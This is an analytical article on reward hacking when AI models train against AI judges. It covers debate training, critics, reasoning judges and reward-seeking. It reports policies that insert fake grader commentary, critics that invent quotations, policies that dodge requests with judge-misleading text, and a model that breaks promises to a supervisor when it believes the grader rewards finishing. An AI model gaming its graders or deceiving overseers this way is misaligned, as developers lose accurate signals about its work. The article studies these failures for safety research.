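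AI models gained much less from reviewing each other's criticism. When exactly one of the two inputs was right, Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly 52% to 56% of the time, barely better than chance. When both were wrong, it found the right answer less than 2% of the time. A chain of reviewers like this one passes an early shared error through to the final decision.

Legal judges also have principled reasons to keep the final decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. An LLM's grades for the written answers differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. The examiners welcomed help with routine work, but one said of AI that "what it must never do is decide for us".

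That may settle the matter for decisions about people, but in AI training, human review is limited mainly by time. Participants in Wen and colleagues' study took about 15 to 25 minutes per question to review the models' work. At 15 minutes each, people would need 25,000 hours to check 100,000 verdicts, and 250 hours to check 1% of them. With so few cases reaching a person, the value of human review depends heavily on whether appeals or the judges' own doubts identify the incorrect verdicts.

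## Training a model against the judge

Most of the tests so far measured judges on a fixed set of answers. During training, each update makes the policy more likely to write the kinds of answers the judge rewarded. A procedural step that improves verdicts on the policy's current answers may therefore do little to improve verdicts on the answers it writes a thousand updates later.

### How a policy finds the judge's mistakes

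Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are right, 38% contain plain errors, and 2% contain errors that happen to look convincing. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of the plain errors, and 98% of the convincing ones. A crude model of training multiplies each kind's share by its acceptance rate, rescales the shares to total 100%, and repeats.

| Rounds of training | Right answers | Plain errors | Convincing errors | Judge accepts |
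|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 60% |
| 3 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 90% |
| 40 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 94% |
| 60 | 15% | 0% | 85% | 97% |

Accuracy climbs quickly while training removes the plain errors. After that, training favours convincing errors over correct answers, because the only remaining difference is that the judge accepts 98% of the convincing errors and 90% of the correct answers. The judge's acceptance rate rises throughout.

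Suppose a critic cuts the judge's acceptance of plain errors from 10% to 2%. It prevents three wrong verdicts in every 100 on the starting answers, but convincing errors still become dominant during training. A second critic doesn't affect plain errors but cuts acceptance of convincing errors from 98% to 80%. It prevents fewer than one wrong verdict in 200 on the starting answers, yet it changes the result of training because right answers now receive a higher reward than any kind of wrong answer. A test on the starting answers would therefore favor the first critic, even though the second is better for training.

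*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of RLHF, describes the same difficulty for reward models. A reward model that closely fits the original comparisons may still be inaccurate once optimisation has moved the policy's answers away from those in the comparisons.

### Measuring exploitation

To detect exploitation, a developer needs a measure that plays no part in the reward. The usual sign is that reward rises while accuracy on questions with known answers stays flat or falls. Another is that the judge's verdicts lose their connection with the truth, which researchers can measure with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

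MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose a judge accepts 54 of 60 right answers and 8 of 40 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.71. Later in training, it accepts 48 of 50 right answers and 40 of 50 wrong ones. The acceptance rate has risen from 62% to 88%, but the share of answers that are right has fallen from 60% to 50%, and the MCC has fallen to 0.25.

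Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with rewards from judges that had no reference answers. The table shows the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters, on problems held back from training. The last column is the fooled fraction,

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts late in training and FPR₀ is the share it accepted at the start. It equals 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer.

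| Judge | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |

None of these judges improved the small policy's mathematics much. The judges may not be the cause, since rewards based on the true answers produced no clear gain either. For the larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, rewards based on the true answers raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, and no judge produced an average gain above 3.7 points at any check.

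The accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose with nearly every judge, but relying on it would have been misleading. Wang checked four of these cases and found that the policy was mostly sampling its most probable answers more consistently. When the policy always gave its most probable answer, accuracy hardly changed. Developers should therefore measure accuracy on new problems and without random sampling.

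Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers at the start were fooled less. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, the correlation between this ability and the fooled fraction was −0.69. Another possible explanation is that exploitation depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. But in a comparison that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the bigger lead over its policy was exploited 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Still, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the policy, whereas scalable oversight has to deal with judges that are smaller than the policy.

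### DeepMind's debate training study

Developers proposed debate as a training method, but most experiments have used it only to improve verdicts. An early exception, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters on questions about long texts and found that judges became more accurate. The paper did not establish whether debate makes the trained model itself better at the task.

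In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a test of that, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training and solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model being trained began slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model judged a stronger one.

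The same policy wrote a solution as solver, then read it as critic and wrote a short critique. The judge then decided whether the solver's final answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues ran the judge eight times per debate. If a share r of the votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of r and the critic 1 − r, so six votes out of eight gave them 0.75 and 0.25. In the one-sided baseline, the judge read only the solution. In a third version, a program compared the final answer with the true one. This version shows roughly what the policy could achieve with accurate rewards.

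| Training method | Peak validation accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Program checks the true answer | 77.3% | 1 |

Using the unrounded figures, the share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 45%

This percentage is imprecise because it depends on a two-point gain and a single run with true answers. The share would have been 57% if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. Kenton and colleagues also counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates how certain the gain is.

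After accuracy peaked, the baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. Under debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. A developer who needs an AI judge usually doesn't have the true answers to check against, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. Comparing the peaks therefore makes the baseline look better than it would be in use.

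Slower learning may explain part of the delay in exploitation, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. It less obviously explains the higher peak.

The baseline solver learned to address the judge instead of the problem, adding commentary that posed as another participant in the grading. The commentary appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the solver did not develop these habits, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

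Tricks of this kind also generalize easily. When Kenton and colleagues used a fifth of the training problems, the policy's gains from the judge's rewards carried over to new problems much better than its gains from true rewards. They suggest that the judge may have the same weakness on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each. A policy might then need only a few exploitable questions to learn a trick that works on all of them.

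Other changes to the procedure failed. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the better one led to faster exploitation than grading each separately. With numbered steps required, accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly. In preliminary runs, neither debates that allowed a draw nor debates with a critic that did not learn did better than the baseline.

### A weaker judge and a second reply

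Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge sooner than the normal one, and a single critique protected its verdicts less well than it had the normal judge's. This time a rebuttal from the solver helped. The judge's verdicts stayed more accurate in three-turn debates than in two-turn debates, and both beat the baseline. With the rebuttal, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it had reached in two-turn debates with the normal judge, and the weakened judge's MCC fell at about the same rate as in those debates, though from a lower starting point.

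The rebuttal added nothing for the normal judge, as Elasky and colleagues also found in tests without training. A right of reply may be worthwhile only when the judge can't check the criticism on its own. With the weakened judge, verdicts improved even though the arguments were poor. The critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the solver answered with accusations and capital letters.

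In another test, the researchers prompted the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction because solving the problem remained an easier way to win, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak with or without a critic. After that, only debate protected the judge from exploitation for long. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to unlearn than an aim acquired in training, so the test is only mildly reassuring about a policy that has learned to mislead its judge.

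### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results required a word limit on the critic. In early runs without one, critiques grew longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

The update formula from the first section may explain why. An answer's weight is its score minus the average score, r − r̄. If the critic persuades the judge to reject everything, right and wrong solutions all score 0, and every weight is 0. In practice, any small differences that remain between scores are mostly noise in the judge's votes, and the solver learns from that noise.

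Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty proportional to any excess. The limit covered critiques and rebuttals, but not the first solution or the private reasoning. All three limits gave similar results, though with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. A court that cut a party's time to stop it from bullying the judge would also risk leaving too little time to explain such an error.

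The critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. Once the model is deployed, they use only the solver's first answer, so they want that answer to survive the harshest attack, even a dishonest one. In their view, the critic doesn't have to be fair as long as its attacks succeed more often against wrong answers than against right ones.

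That changes what to conclude from the earlier experiments, in which a critic that was free to agree seemed to help most. Here the usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. But its reward was 1 − r whether or not the solution was correct, and by the end it rarely conceded. A prompt that told it to attack led to the same behaviour. A developer who wants a critic to stay free to agree has to reward it for agreeing with correct solutions, which requires knowing the correct answers.

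Even having the true answers may not be enough to train a critic to lead a judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues used true answers to reward a critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or rarely changed.

The decline in concessions is also weak evidence about collusion. Although both roles shared the same parameters, opposed rewards taught the critic to attack its own copy. But nobody planted flaws to test whether the critic would fail to report any. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and that models that are already misaligned could collude. They expect training to prevent collusion only if it begins before the models have a reason to collude.

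### When critics learn to exploit the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time but were less successful at protecting the judge. Their critics learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emphatic language whether or not the solutions contained a mistake, and the judge increasingly rejected correct work. The solutions still became more accurate.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
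|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Problems | Hard for the policy at the start | Easier, and largely within the policy's ability |
| Reasoning | Long private reasoning | At most 768 tokens |
| Last word in the longer format | Solver | Critic |
| Accuracy of solutions | Rose, then held | Rose |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed fairly accurate | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

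Kenton and colleagues think the difficulty of the problems is a key difference. The Qwen model could already solve most of the easier set, and they believe this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. Difficulty also affects how often a critic can win honestly. A critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 10% of the time if 90% of solutions are right, but up to 40% if 60% are right. To win more often than that, it has to discredit good work. However, the limit on reasoning must have made the Qwen solver less accurate, so it's hard to say how much of the contrast difficulty explains. The DeepMind critics also had a much tighter word limit and, in the longer format, no chance to speak last.

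The solver's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because the update depends on differences between scores. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones before the critic is trained, and 30% and 5% afterwards. It now rejects most right solutions but still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so training still favours them. Exploitation by the solver does more damage because it can make a wrong solution score higher than a right one. False rejections mostly slow training down, though learning stops if the judge rejects everything.

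Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied these effects without the expense of training a model. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then imitated the pressure of training by selecting the ones a weak judge scored best. Picking the best of ten random draws raises the top-scored solution's chance of selection from 2% to 1 − (49/50)¹⁰ = 18%. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge preferred lowered true accuracy, but adding a critic reversed this effect.

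Selecting the most damaging critiques, however, made no significant difference. Despite the apparent conflict, this result can be consistent with DeepMind's finding that a critic has to learn alongside the solver. Selection can only choose among solutions the model would already write, which a fixed critic may be able to handle, whereas reinforcement learning can lead the solver to tricks the critic has never encountered. The selection experiment also covered only 28 problems in its main analysis, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from training the critic.

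The prover–estimator protocol, which rewards one side for exposing errors in the other's probabilities, has also had a first test with reinforcement learning. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou applied the protocol to reasoning over long texts and reported misaligned incentives, although they had designed the rewards to match the theory.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Asking a judge to reason first is another way to improve its verdicts, whether or not the reasoning faithfully explains them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested what this does in training, using open-ended requests that have no answer key. They had a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, act as the reference judge and score about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores.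 Finally, they trained three policies against the smaller judges and had the reference judge grade the results.

The small judges that gave a score immediately came in four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the policies exploited all of them. The policies' scores from the training judge approached the maximum, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. With a larger training judge, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and fell later. A penalty for moving far from the starting policy did not prevent the fall, and neither did detailed criteria that the reference judge had written for each request.

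By contrast, the reference judge's scores kept rising for policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The training judges' agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers was a poor predictor of this difference.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policy's reference score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Fell |
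| 14B, immediate score, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasons first | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasons first | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasons first, never shown the reference judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell |

The second and third judges do almost equally well on the usual test, as do the fourth and fifth, so a developer who used that test to choose within either pair would have left the outcome of training to chance.

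Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the most successful policy, which they had trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently avoided the request and surrounded its non-answer with text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be. They revised the reference judge's instructions several times to target this pattern, without success. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

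Reasoning therefore shifted the exploitation to forms the reference judge couldn't detect. One possible cause is that the successful small judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning and picked up its weaknesses. A policy that exploited those weaknesses in a small judge would then also have exploited them in the reference judge. GPT-4.1 is not an entirely independent check either, since OpenAI developed both it and gpt-oss-120b. Zhou similarly found that training against a panel of three judges also raised a fourth judge's acceptance of wrong answers.

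A short test can miss this failure. The policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates before their reference scores rose sharply, so a trial of 500 updates would have shown steady progress and no problem with the judge. Without known answers, even the full run would have looked like a success until somebody read the output.

### Policies that follow the grader

A policy can exploit one judge's weakness without any general concept of a grader. It would be more worrying if the policy learned to work out what any given grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It's hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and one that tries to help the user behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpful answers.

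The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one option and the user or developer prefers the other. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If f is one option, ¬f the other, G the grader and D the rival authority, the measure is

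gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where R is how often the model chooses f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The options were usually matters of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.

They applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, a version without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model at later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its choices changed much less when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, so it is unlikely that the model had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

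In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Breaks the promise, if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise, if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest otherwise. An evaluation in which honesty obviously earned the reward would therefore have shown an improvement. Højmark and colleagues also compared the original gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one coding choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the version trained to cheat and 33 for the original.

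All the evidence of a trend comes from one training run, and the method assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. If the trend is general, it limits what better procedures can achieve. A critic or a second judge can make it harder to get reward for a bad answer, but a reward-seeking policy that receives accurate grades still learns to seek the grader's approval, and it may stop behaving well when it believes it isn't being graded.

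### Recusal and appeal under training pressure

No published experiment appears to have tested recusal or appeal during training. DeepMind's judge and policy both came from the Gemini 2.5 family, so a strict recusal rule would have disqualified the judge, and the study had no unrelated judge for comparison. In Wang's results for judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen policy fooled the Qwen judge much less than it fooled the Llama and OLMo judges. But the Qwen judge was also the best of the three at telling right from wrong answers before training, which could explain the difference even if family had no effect.

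A proper test of recusal would use two policies from different families, A and B, and one judge from each family, with the judges matched for initial accuracy. Each policy would train against each judge. If h_AB is the fooled fraction when policy A trains against judge B, the effect of being related is

½ × [(h_AA + h_BB) − (h_AB + h_BA)]

Each policy and each judge appears once on each side of the subtraction, so a generally weak judge or a generally exploitative policy doesn't distort the result. A positive value would mean that policies exploit related judges more than unrelated ones.

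The closest work to an appeal is the automatic referral of unfamiliar cases to a second judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a fast reward model to compare pairs of answers and estimate how unfamiliar each pair is. During training, the reward model judges familiar pairs, and a slower judge that reasons first handles unfamiliar ones. Referring the unfamiliar pairs produced better verdicts and a better policy than referring the same number at random. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a method that needs less compute, giving doubtful scores less weight in the update, and reports less reward hacking.

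Both methods suit training, because a changing policy will produce answers unfamiliar to the judge. But like any escalation, they miss the first judge's confident mistakes, which an appeal by the losing side might catch.

To test that, a developer could train copies of the same policy on questions whose correct answers only the researchers could see. The first copy would train without appeals, the second with random reviews of verdicts, and the third with appeals that the solver and critic could choose to file for a fee. The second and third should have the same number of reviews. Training should last at least the thousand or so updates that the Meta and Yale policies needed to find their best trick, and the main measure would be final rather than peak accuracy.

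The developer would also have to track the appeals at each stage. The share of contested verdicts that were wrong would show whether the parties still choose the right verdicts to contest, and the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer overturns would show whether the parties have learned to exploit the reviewer too.
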